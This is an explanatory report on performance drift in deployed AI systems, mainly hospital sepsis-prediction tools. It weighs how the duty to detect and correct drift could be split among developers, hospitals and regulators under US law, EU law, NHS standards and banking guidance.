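# Who should be responsible for detecting performance drift in deployed AI systems

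## What performance drift is and which parties could detect it

Performance drift is a change over time, usually for the worse, in how well a deployed artificial intelligence (AI) system does its task. A company that builds a predictive system fits a model to old records and tests it on other old records. If the results are good enough, the company sells the system, which then has to work on later people and events. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) defines drift as "a deterioration in algorithm performance over time". Other writers use "drift" alone to mean a change in the data, whether or not it makes the predictions worse.

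Unlike ordinary software, which tends to fail visibly with a crash or an error message, a predictive model can keep returning answers in the right format while more and more of them are wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls this silent failure. Silent degradation is drift of this kind that nobody discloses to the people it affects.

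A hospital might buy a tool that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a severe immune response to infection. Sepsis kills about 270,000 people a year in the United States, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. One such tool, from the company Bayesian Health, reads the patient's initial complaint, laboratory results, vital signs, procedures and medications, and adds a flag such as "sepsis risk high" to the patient's record, according to Healthcare Dive. The developer, which EU law calls the provider and device law calls the manufacturer, builds and updates the model. The deployer, here the hospital, uses it on its patients. The regulator decides whether the developer may sell it. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which counts time-critical sepsis alerts as medical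 devices, according to the training provider CITI Program. The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's tool on 30 April 2026.

### Four causes, and who controls them

The sepsis tool, f, uses a patient's data, X, to predict whether the patient develops sepsis, y. Its performance in a given month depends on f and on the distribution of that month's patients, P(X, y) = P(X)P(y|X), where P(X) is the mix of patients and P(y|X) is the chance of sepsis given a set of readings. If performance has really changed, at least one of f, P(X) and P(y|X) has changed. A change in how the hospital records X alters both distributions in the recorded data, even if the patients are the same as before. It is worth listing separately because somebody can usually undo it.

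The cases a system receives may change, for example when a city hospital takes over some rural practices and begins admitting a different population. Statisticians call this covariate shift if only the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes it from label shift, as when sepsis becomes more or less common but septic patients look the same as before. The hospital would know about a merger long before the developer could.

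The link between inputs and outcomes can also change, so that the same readings carry a different risk, which is called concept drift. During the first Covid wave, fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as it had, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis tool. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives a slower example, in which predictions of heart disease in England became less accurate as more people took statins. The definition of a case can change too. After the US Medicare programme introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while reported mortality among sepsis patients fell, as one would expect if hospitals had begun to code milder cases. Developers and hospitals don't control new viruses, and payers and medical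 societies rewrite the definitions.

The hospital has more control over the equipment and record-keeping that supply the tool's data. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care whose accuracy dropped suddenly when the data came from a different records program, because the new program stored identical measurements slightly differently. Changing the model's input data fixed the problem. The paper also cites a finding that, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time at which a doctor ordered the test was more useful to a predictive model than the result. A hospital that adds a test to a standard bundle of orders can therefore unintentionally raise its patients' risk scores. The hospital makes these decisions, but a supplier's routine update may change the equipment or records software without the hospital's knowledge. Sometimes the supplier is also the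 tool's developer. Epic Systems, for example, developed the sepsis model Michigan was using and also sells the records software.

The system itself can also change. A locked model stays the same until its developer updates it, and an update can make it worse for some users. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, and customers reach it over the internet. The company may also route some requests to a different model or introduce a fault in the serving software, and the customer sees only the answers. The developer or host is responsible for these changes. Responsibility for the threshold at which a risk score triggers an alert is mixed. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review by an expert group that the UK medicines and devices regulator convened, treats the threshold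 as something the manufacturer changes on clinical advice. Yet Michigan's hospital used a threshold of 6 for Epic's score, and many others used 5 or 6, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

In practice the causes overlap, and Rotalinti and colleagues regard measuring each one's share of a decline as an open problem. A rule that held whoever caused a decline responsible for it would require working out those shares in every case, which nobody can yet do reliably.

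### Measuring a decline

The table gives invented counts for 1,000 patients in each of three periods: when the hospital starts using the tool, after the tool's performance has declined, and when sepsis is half as common but the tool works as before.

| | At the start | After a decline | Sepsis half as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged (sensitivity) | 80 (80%) | 65 (65%) | 40 (80%) |
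| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 900 | 950 |
| Of these, flagged (false-alarm rate) | 90 (10%) | 180 (20%) | 95 (10%) |
| Flags that are right (predictive value) | 80 of 170 (47%) | 65 of 245 (27%) | 40 of 135 (30%) |
| Septic/non-septic pairs in the right order (AUC) | 81,000 of 90,000 (0.90) | 72,000 of 90,000 (0.80) | 42,750 of 47,500 (0.90) |
| Sepsis cases among 200 patients given a 5% risk (calibration) | 10 | 20 | 5 |

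Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of patients without sepsis whom it flags. Both depend on the score threshold for flagging a patient. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one septic and one non-septic patient in which the septic patient has the higher score. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates. If the tool is well calibrated, about 10 of every 200 patients given a 5% risk should develop sepsis.

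In the right-hand column, the tool catches the same share of cases and ranks patients as well as before, but far fewer of its alerts are right and its risk figures are about double what they should be, so whether it has got worse depends on the measure. Something similar happened to a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Kolla and colleagues found that its predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3% over four years with no notable change in sensitivity. Most of the fall follows arithmetically from the outcome becoming rarer.

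A real decline in a model's performance can look small at the bedside. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a sepsis model built from 2008–2010 intensive-care data and applied to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. A doctor who sees a few such patients a week would have trouble noticing the change.

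### Tools that never worked at the site

A poor result today is evidence of drift only if the tool did better at the same place before. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes with an AUC of 0.91 at the university hospital where researchers developed it and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. The AUC was lower at the second hospital because the model did not suit the patients there, not because its performance had declined over time.

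Accounts of Epic's sepsis model often confuse the cases it missed at Michigan in 2018 and 2019 with a separate problem, its false alerts in spring 2020. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan and links this to changes that came with the pandemic, although the data came from before the pandemic.

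The distinction affects who should have acted. A hospital can detect a bad fit before the tool affects patient care by running it silently for a while and comparing its flags with patient outcomes. Detecting drift requires continued monitoring as well as that first local measurement, because without it nobody can tell later whether the tool has declined or has performed this way from the start.

### What a monitor can watch

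Inputs are the easiest signal to monitor. A program compares this month's ages, laboratory values and missing fields with those from a reference period, and it can warn on the same day because it needs no diagnoses. It will catch a broken data feed quickly, but it can miss concept drift entirely, since the inputs may look the same while their relationship to patient outcomes has changed. It also raises warnings when the tool is still working well, because, as Rotalinti and colleagues point out, a tool may keep ranking patients correctly after the mix of patients has shifted. The hospital may still want to know about such a shift, because it can substantially change the number of patients above the treatment threshold.

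Outputs are nearly as easy to collect, but they are hard to interpret. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out an oversight scheme for hospital radiology, lists changes in alert rates among the signals to follow, along with clusters of discrepancies and repeated incident reports. In the hospitals that the University of Michigan IHPI describes, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while patient numbers fell by 35%. Alerts rose partly because the remaining patients were sicker, so a working tool should have produced more of them. Accuracy can also change while the number of alerts stays the same. The 170 flags in the table's first column could be 80 right and 90 wrong, or 60 right and 110 wrong.

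The only direct way to measure performance is to compare each prediction with what turned out to be true, known as the ground truth. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, cites research that describes ground-truth labels as often late, expensive or missing altogether. The veterans' score can't be checked for 90 days, and there may be no agreed truth to check a chatbot's answer against. Sepsis alerts are also hard to assess because they can change the outcome they are checked against. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the record shows a false alarm, so a tool that doctors act on can look worse than one they ignore.

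The parties have access to different data. The hospital has its patients' outcomes and, for a tool that runs inside its records system, the tool's inputs and outputs. A developer that hosts its model can see inputs and outputs across all its customers, but it seldom learns what happened to the patient afterwards. The regulator has none of this data until someone sends it. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked outsiders which monitoring methods they already used at scale in clinics. Published evidence of such use is thin. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 contain no formal evaluation and nine evaluate the approach or tool in live use.

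### Detecting, reporting and correcting

"Responsibility for drift" covers detecting a decline in performance, reporting it and correcting it. Detecting it requires data and someone to analyse them. Reporting it means telling those who rely on the system, including other customers, and the regulator where the law requires it. Correcting it can mean retraining or recalibrating the model, adjusting the threshold, repairing the data feed, returning to an earlier version or switching the tool off.

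One party can rarely handle performance drift alone. A hospital that finds its sepsis tool failing can switch it off the same day, but it normally cannot retrain a model that belongs to someone else, and it may have no way to warn other hospitals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes giving a hospital's oversight staff authority to suspend a tool and to "mandate system updates or retraining", but a hospital that bought its tool can require those changes only if the contract allows it. The developer can retrain the model if it learns of the problem, but it may then need the regulator's permission. For example, the FDA's record for Bayesian Health's tool shows no authorised predetermined change control plan, which would approve specified updates in advance, so a significant change would generally require a new application.

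Diagnosing drift does not fit clearly into either detection or correction. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that clinicians and manufacturers first check whether performance has really fallen, then look for changes in the patients or the measurements, and then review how the hospital labels its cases. The hospital holds most of that information, but the developer has much of the skill needed to interpret it. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) advises health organisations to name in advance who is accountable for finding the root cause.

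Published views still differ on who should do what. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues wrote in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the clinicians who use a system are generally responsible for identifying and reporting emerging problems. Rotalinti and colleagues (2026) found that emerging guidance gives manufacturers primary responsibility, while regulators enforce that duty and seldom monitor continuously themselves. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns algorithmic drift to developers and the safety of clinical workflows to the organisations that adopt the tools. Participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues were still asking who should monitor and, if a monitor finds something, "who can act on it?"

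Some argue that the developer should be responsible because it knows the model, can compare performance across many customers and is usually the only party able to repair it. Others favor the deployer because drift occurs at a particular site, and only the deployer can see the outcomes of patients there. Supporters of a regulator or shared monitoring body argue that developers and deployers both have reasons not to disclose a decline, and that someone has to combine their partial information.

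## The case for making the developer responsible

The developer of a sepsis tool used by 100 hospitals knows what data went into the model, which readings most affect the score and what each update changed. A hospital that finds a decline in performance usually has to ask the developer to retrain the model, so the repair can start sooner if the developer monitors the model's performance.

The developer can also compare hospitals, which helps to find the cause of a drop in performance. Suppose sensitivity falls at one hospital in a week when the developer issued an update and the hospital switched to new records software. The hospital can't tell from its own figures which change caused the drop. But if the other 99 hospitals installed the same update and still catch as many cases as before, the developer can infer that the records software is the more likely cause.

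Making the developer responsible would also save money, because the monitoring system would be designed only once. Suppose, with invented figures, that designing the system costs $200,000 and running it costs $10,000 a year at each hospital. If 100 hospitals each design their own, they spend $21 million in the first year. If the developer designs one for all of them, the total is $1.2 million, or $12,000 per hospital. In general, with n customers, a design cost F and a yearly local running cost v, the first-year cost falls from n(F + v) to F + nv. The local cost remains because someone at each site still has to establish which patients had sepsis.

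The developer's profit from sales, often given as a reason it should pay, matters more as an incentive. A developer that bears the cost of a decline has a reason to build a tool that holds up. Customers, however, are likely to pay for the monitoring in the end. The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' lobby, notes in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that application fees for new devices have often reached hospitals as higher prices, and monitoring costs would presumably do the same. The saving from making the developer responsible comes from doing the design work once.

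### What the FDA heard in 2025

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The FDA acknowledged that developers evaluate many such devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these methods can't predict how a device will behave as clinics change. It asked which data sources people use, what prompts them to investigate further and how they respond to a decline. It proposed no policy and did not ask who should do the monitoring. Many of the replies, which numbered more than 100 according to MedTech Dive, addressed that question anyway.

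The American Hospital Association wrote that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". It argued that hospitals often can't see enough of a model's workings to find its flaws, and that some, especially rural ones, lack the staff to try. It asked for standards that would set performance metrics and thresholds for further investigation for vendors, and require them to keep users informed. Monitoring would range from occasional revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on the device's risk. The American College of Surgeons also said vendors should be responsible for monitoring.

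The hospital association wanted an exemption, though, for administrative software and for clinical decision support tools, whose recommendations a clinician reviews independently. US law already excludes certain decision support tools from the definition of a medical device. The association's practical reason was that hospitals may need such a tool for only about six months. But decision support tools can drift too, and under this proposal their vendors would have no duty to the FDA to check for it.

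Pathologists were more willing to do the monitoring themselves. US laboratory rules already require quality control at least daily when a test is in use and further checks every six months. The College of American Pathologists calls the same timetable appropriate for AI in its *CAP Response to FDA Measuring and Evaluating AI Performance* (2025). It wants information from developers, including tables that show how the AI and human experts performed on each case in the developer's own validation studies.

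Device companies mostly wanted no new duties. AdvaMed, their main US trade group, argued that existing quality-system rules already cover monitoring. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association added that locked models may not need special monitoring.

The patients who replied asked for openness. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted developers to disclose when they update a model and patients to learn how AI tools are used in decisions about their care. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, said that patients experience a malfunctioning device as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their treatment has changed. A developer that tracks only sensitivity and AUC would not record these effects. The American Medical Informatics Association (2025) also asked developers to be open about retraining, shifts in performance and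 what they do to correct them.

The hospitals and the manufacturers each favoured an arrangement that would spare their own members most of the new work. Their preferences are therefore weak evidence of who would do it best, and each of their reasons needs to be checked separately.

### Whether a locked model can drift

The Medical Device Manufacturers Association thought that models that update themselves on new data might need specific monitoring, while locked models might carry less risk.

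Locking a model addresses only one of the four causes of drift, a change in the system itself, and addresses it only partly. The hospital can still change the alert threshold, and a hosted model's serving software can still develop a fault. Locking doesn't prevent drift caused by a merger that brings in different patients, a virus that changes what a fever indicates, or a records program that stores the same measurement in a new form, because the model keeps applying the relationships in its training data. A model that retrains itself on recent cases might adapt to such changes, so a locked model can be more vulnerable to them.

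The American College of Radiology (2025) told the FDA that an AI system's performance in practice can change "even when the underlying model remains the same", because scanners, imaging protocols and the mix of patients change. The way radiologists use the system can also change. A radiologist who gets too many alerts, or reviews them at night, may override them more often out of fatigue or accept them too readily.

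Locking also makes one common kind of test useless for finding drift, because a locked model gets the same score every time the developer reruns it on its original test set. The College of American Pathologists makes a related point about the standard check on laboratories, in which an outside body sends them all identical specimens. An AI tool could do well on those specimens while its performance on a laboratory's own patients declined.

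The manufacturers are right that a model that updates itself can go wrong in an additional way, and it probably needs more frequent checks. The American Hospital Association makes the opposite mistake when it describes AI tools in general as continually updating. Whether a tool is locked affects which problems its developer should check for, but doesn't determine whether the developer should monitor it.

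Possible harm is a better guide than unpredictability to which devices need surveillance. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, would concentrate AI-specific surveillance on devices that have unpredictable output and could also do patients meaningful harm. The harm condition makes sense, but the unpredictability condition is risky if "unpredictable" means that a model might give different answers to the same input. A locked sepsis score always gives the same answer to the same readings, and it can still miss more cases of sepsis every year.

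### Monitoring duties in American law

AdvaMed's argument rests on the FDA's quality-system regulation, which governs how manufacturers design devices, produce them and deal with problems after sale. Since February 2026 the regulation has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes the clauses the manufacturers rely on. They require a company to monitor feedback, handle complaints, control products that don't meet requirements and make improvements, including through post-market surveillance. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already collect device logs as well as complaints.

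These duties require a developer to deal with evidence of a decline once it receives it, but they are very general. They don't require the developer of a sepsis tool to compare its alerts with diagnoses, or specify how often to do so or how large a fall in performance should cause concern. Complaints are a poor substitute for that comparison because doctors can easily miss a decline. Logs can show a change in inputs or alerts, but not which patients had sepsis. RAPS also lists complaint handling and feedback among the problems that FDA inspectors have recorded most often under the new regulation, across all kinds of devices.

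The FDA could say what it expects of AI developers within the existing system, and its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions: Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, partly does so. Under the draft, a developer that relies on performance monitoring to control a device's risks should describe its monitoring plan when it applies to sell the device. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, from the law firm Fenwick, describes the agency's position as having moved towards "comprehensive, prescriptive recommendations". AdvaMed objected that the draft did not fully acknowledge the quality-system rules, according to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*.

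The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year that began that month. Even final guidance would not bind developers, who may satisfy the law in other ways. In August, the FDA (2026) opened another consultation, on generative AI devices, and again asked about monitoring after sale. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

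The FDA may not have the power to go much further. In *Request for Comments*, a law blog post urging manufacturers to reply, Newberger (2025) asks what legal authority the agency would have to add conditions to devices it has already authorised without them. She argues that Congress would have to change the statute to create new duties for AI devices alone. This is a reasonable objection to a blanket rule, but section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already allows the FDA to order surveillance of certain devices, including moderate- and high-risk ones whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. A sepsis tool could plausibly qualify, although the FDA would have to order its manufacturer to conduct surveillance rather than rely on a general duty.

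### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

European law is more explicit. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up a post-market monitoring system proportionate to the risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. It must use the data, which may come from deployers or other sources, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy.

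Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, and the recitals of its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cite delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. In the amended text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in another chapter.

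The EU's monitoring requirement has almost nothing to apply to yet because the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) includes medical devices among these products. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

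Systems already on the market when those dates arrive stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, except for systems intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), one lawful sale before the deadline lets a developer keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations. A locked sepsis tool that goes on sale in 2027 could therefore run for years without its developer having any duty under Article 72. The duty would begin if the developer changed the design significantly to fix a decline in performance, which could discourage such a fix.

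The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already requires manufacturers to gather and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime. There is often no comparable product law for hiring or credit-scoring tools.

### Liability for a tool that declines after sale

A monitoring duty requires the developer to check for a decline in performance. Liability makes the developer pay for the harm if it fails to prevent a decline, but lets it decide how much monitoring is worthwhile. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older products. Under both, an injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, including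 AI systems and software that customers use over the internet.

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. A developer whose tool worked well when sold and drifted later would have had a good chance of succeeding with that defence. Article 11 of the new directive removes the defence when the defect results from software, an update or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, provided the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has that control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else.

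If a developer could have updated a locked sepsis tool but let its performance decline until a patient was harmed, the developer can't defend itself by proving that the tool once worked. The directive doesn't require anyone to issue updates, and a developer that supplied an update isn't liable for the hospital's failure to install it.

A developer also gets little protection from not having checked for drift. A manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the test is the state of scientific and technical knowledge, not what the company itself knew. If the product is still under the manufacturer's control, the test covers the whole period of control. A developer will struggle to use this defence if comparing alerts with diagnoses would have revealed the decline and it never did so.

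The economic argument for such a rule is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That is the developer when the harm comes from a bad update, but it is the hospital when the hospital changed a data feed without telling anyone, since it could have prevented the harm by sending an email.

Liability also depends on someone discovering the failure. A patient whose sepsis went unflagged has to show that a properly working tool would have raised an alert and that the alert would have made a difference. The directive helps by letting courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence and, where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, presume a defect or causal link. But patients who don't know there should have been an alert won't sue, and silent degradation is likely to produce many of them. The directive also covers only certain harms to individuals,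 chiefly injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, so a hospital whose nurses spent a year responding to false alarms would have to rely on its contract.

### Getting patient outcomes to the developer

The most serious objection to making the developer responsible for detecting drift is that the developer seldom learns what happened to the patients. Without that information, the duty achieves little.

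Supporters usually answer that the sales contract can require the hospital to share the data. Each month the hospital might send every patient's score, any alert the tool raised and the final diagnosis, using an agreed definition of sepsis. It could also promise to warn the developer before changing its laboratory equipment or records software. In return, the developer would report the results and give notice of its updates.

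According to the American College of Radiology, some vendors already have agreements with hospitals that let them use images and radiologists' final reports to train and improve later versions of their models. These vendors could also use the reports to check the current version. Privacy is a manageable problem, at least in radiology. The college runs a national registry of AI performance whose software removes identifying details at the hospital and sends only a limited set of data, and a developer could use the same method.

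The law only partly supports this kind of contract. The amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its model and component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. That helps a developer that builds on another company's model. But Article 72 refers only to data that deployers "may" provide, and does not itself entitle the developer to any diagnoses.

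A contract also can't make a hospital send information it doesn't have. The College of American Pathologists gives the example of an AI system that predicts from a tissue image whether a prostate cancer carries a particular mutation. A pathologist can't confirm the prediction by looking at the slide, so unless someone pays for a molecular test, the hospital has no ground truth to send.

Hospitals that can supply good data are likely to have more resources. If 20 of the 100 hospitals send outcomes, the developer may know much about performance at large teaching hospitals but very little about performance at rural ones, where patients and equipment may differ most from those in the training data. Making data a condition of sale would not solve this, because hospitals unable to provide it would lose the tool. The developer could instead pay staff to review a sample of patient records at those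 hospitals and recover the expense through the price it charges all 100.

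## The case for making the deployer responsible

The hospital already has the diagnoses that a developer has to obtain by contract. It knows which patients turned out to have sepsis and which of them the tool flagged, so it can compare the two without waiting for outside data.

Much drift is also local, caused for example by a merger or a new records program. Suppose 100 hospitals of equal size use a tool that catches 80% of sepsis cases, and new laboratory equipment at one of them cuts its rate to 50%. The rate across all 100 falls only to 79.7%, a change nobody would notice. The developer could find the drop by calculating each hospital's rate separately, provided that this hospital sends its diagnoses. The hospital has only its own rate to check, and it knows that it has just replaced its equipment.

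The hospital also decides who receives the alerts and what they do next. If nurses stop answering alerts after months of false alarms, fewer patients get early treatment even though the tool's sensitivity stays at 80%, and the hospital is the party most likely to see this. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from an agency of the US Commerce Department, quotes the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted regulators to focus on operators because "operators make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". That argument applies to this kind of decline, but it goes too far for a sepsis tool in general, because the developer chose the readings and the training data. The NTIA itself wanted to hold both parties accountable.

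Finally, the hospital can act fastest. In the invented counts given earlier, the decline meant 15 more missed cases among every 100 patients with sepsis. Retraining the model might take the developer months, but the hospital can switch it off the same day. Whether it should depends on how well its staff would manage without the tool. After the decline, the tool still flagged 65 septic patients, along with 180 false alarms. If doctors would have recognised 60 of those 65 anyway, the tool adds only five cases and is probably not worth keeping, but if they would have recognised only 30, switching it off would do harm. The hospital can estimate that number from its records from before it bought the tool, while the developer usually can't.

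### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the main duties of deployers, those who use high-risk systems. They must monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use", and what they must do next depends on what they find (European Commission, *Article 26*).

| What the deployer finds | Whom it must tell | How soon | Must it stop using the system? |
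|---|---|---|---|
| Information relevant to the developer's own monitoring | The developer | No deadline | No |
| Reason to think that the system, used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | The developer or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | Without undue delay | Yes |
| A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health | The developer first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately | Not because of the incident alone, but the rule on risks may also apply |

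In draft guidance issued in September 2025, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields. If the developer doesn't answer within that time, its obligations for serious incidents pass to the deployer.

The reference to the instructions is the weak point, because the developer writes them. One developer might tell hospitals to compare alerts with diagnoses every quarter, while another might tell them only to watch for error messages. Article 13 requires the instructions to include the system's expected accuracy, which gives the hospital a figure to compare with its own. But Article 26 doesn't specify which measure of performance to use, how often to check it or how large a decline should cause concern. A hospital could follow poor instructions faithfully and miss a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 65%. It would then have no "reason to think"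 anything was wrong, so its duties to report and suspend would never begin.

Article 26 also covers some of the causes of drift. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, which could oblige a hospital to check its sepsis tool after a merger. The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months of logs would be too short to reveal a slow decline. The veterans' risk score described earlier lost predictive value over four years, and a hospital that had deleted its early logs could not have compared the score's early and later performance.

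Article 26, unlike Article 72, is in the part of the Act that the European Union postponed, so it will bind deployers only when the rules on high-risk systems take effect in December 2027 and August 2028. Many deployers may not be expecting this duty. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a consultant who prepares deployers for the Act says he repeatedly meets the misconception that compliance is "the vendor's job." This is one consultant's impression, but the Act could easily encourage the belief because it gives developers a monitoring duty too.

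### NHS guidance and the DCB0160 standard

British guidance is more direct about drift. The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies* instructs adopters, its word for deployers, to monitor continuously for a decline in the model's performance. When the developer wants to update the model or add a feature, the adopter must assess the effect and work with the developer to make sure the change is safe. A hospital could do this by running the new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks and comparing their flags.

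The developer of a medical device must still by law monitor it after sale, and the adopter has a responsibility to help. Adopters should report concerns through their own risk-management process, to the developer, and to the medicines and devices regulator through its Yellow Card system. The NHS also warns them not to assume that the developer will be solely liable for harm, because the law is unsettled. If drift makes a tool work less well for some groups of patients than others, the adopter may face a claim under the Equality Act.

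The guidance calls for particular care with systems that the developer no longer supports. When a company goes out of business or abandons a product, a hospital that keeps using it is the only party left to monitor it, so a rule that relied on developers alone would not cover these systems.

For England and Wales, the guidance describes this monitoring as a legal requirement under DCB0160, a standard that requires organisations using health IT to assess and manage the clinical risks of introducing and using a system. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. Both standards date from 2009, and their current versions from 2018. However, NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty than having to comply. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying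 law. New information standards have been able to carry a duty to comply since July 2025, and that duty has been able to extend to IT suppliers since February 2026, but NHS England has not yet revised DCB0129 and DCB0160 to use these powers.

DCB0160 was not written with AI in mind. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers, and all of them identified critical gaps in the standards, including the governance of AI. Participants also wanted stronger monitoring of systems in use and considered the current compliance checks insufficient. NHS England then opened a consultation on revising both standards, closing on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. Until the standards are revised, English hospitals are told fairly clearly to look for drift but have little reason to fear an inspection if they don't.

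### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

In the United States, the main statement of deployers' duties in medicine comes from two private bodies: the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups. Their September 2025 guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, calls local monitoring "critical", on the grounds that hospitals often use tools that someone else developed and that may get no consistent outside review, especially at the hospital itself.

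The guidance advises a hospital to test its tools regularly, compare their outputs with known values, track the outcomes that matter for each use, and report continuing errors to its leaders and the vendor. Tools that influence clinical decisions need more frequent checks than tools that help with paperwork. The hospital should also have a way for the vendor to tell it about model changes, because an update may make an unplanned check necessary. If performance falls badly after an update, the hospital should treat it as a patient safety event and, where appropriate, share the details without names through an independent body.

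The two organisations let a hospital use its own staff, hire an outside firm or rely on a dashboard from the vendor, but the hospital should discuss the choice when it negotiates the purchase. This flexibility is sensible for a small hospital. But a vendor chooses what its dashboard shows, so the hospital should at least check some of the figures against its own diagnoses.

In 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Its standards include monitoring and validating the performance of AI. CHAI had published playbooks with more practical detail a week earlier, after workshops and consultation with more than 100 healthcare organisations. The scheme certifies that a hospital has a process for detecting a decline in performance,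 but not that individual tools, such as its sepsis model, still work. Hospitals that already monitor well are also the most likely to apply.

### How US banks handle models they buy

Banks have worked under this kind of responsibility for longer than hospitals. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. Under it, banks were responsible for the models they bought as well as those they built. A bank that bought a credit score from an outside company was expected to validate the score and keep checking it, even if the seller kept the formula secret.

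On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the principle on bought models. It acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still considers it sound practice for the bank to validate the model, monitor it and compare its outputs with real outcomes.

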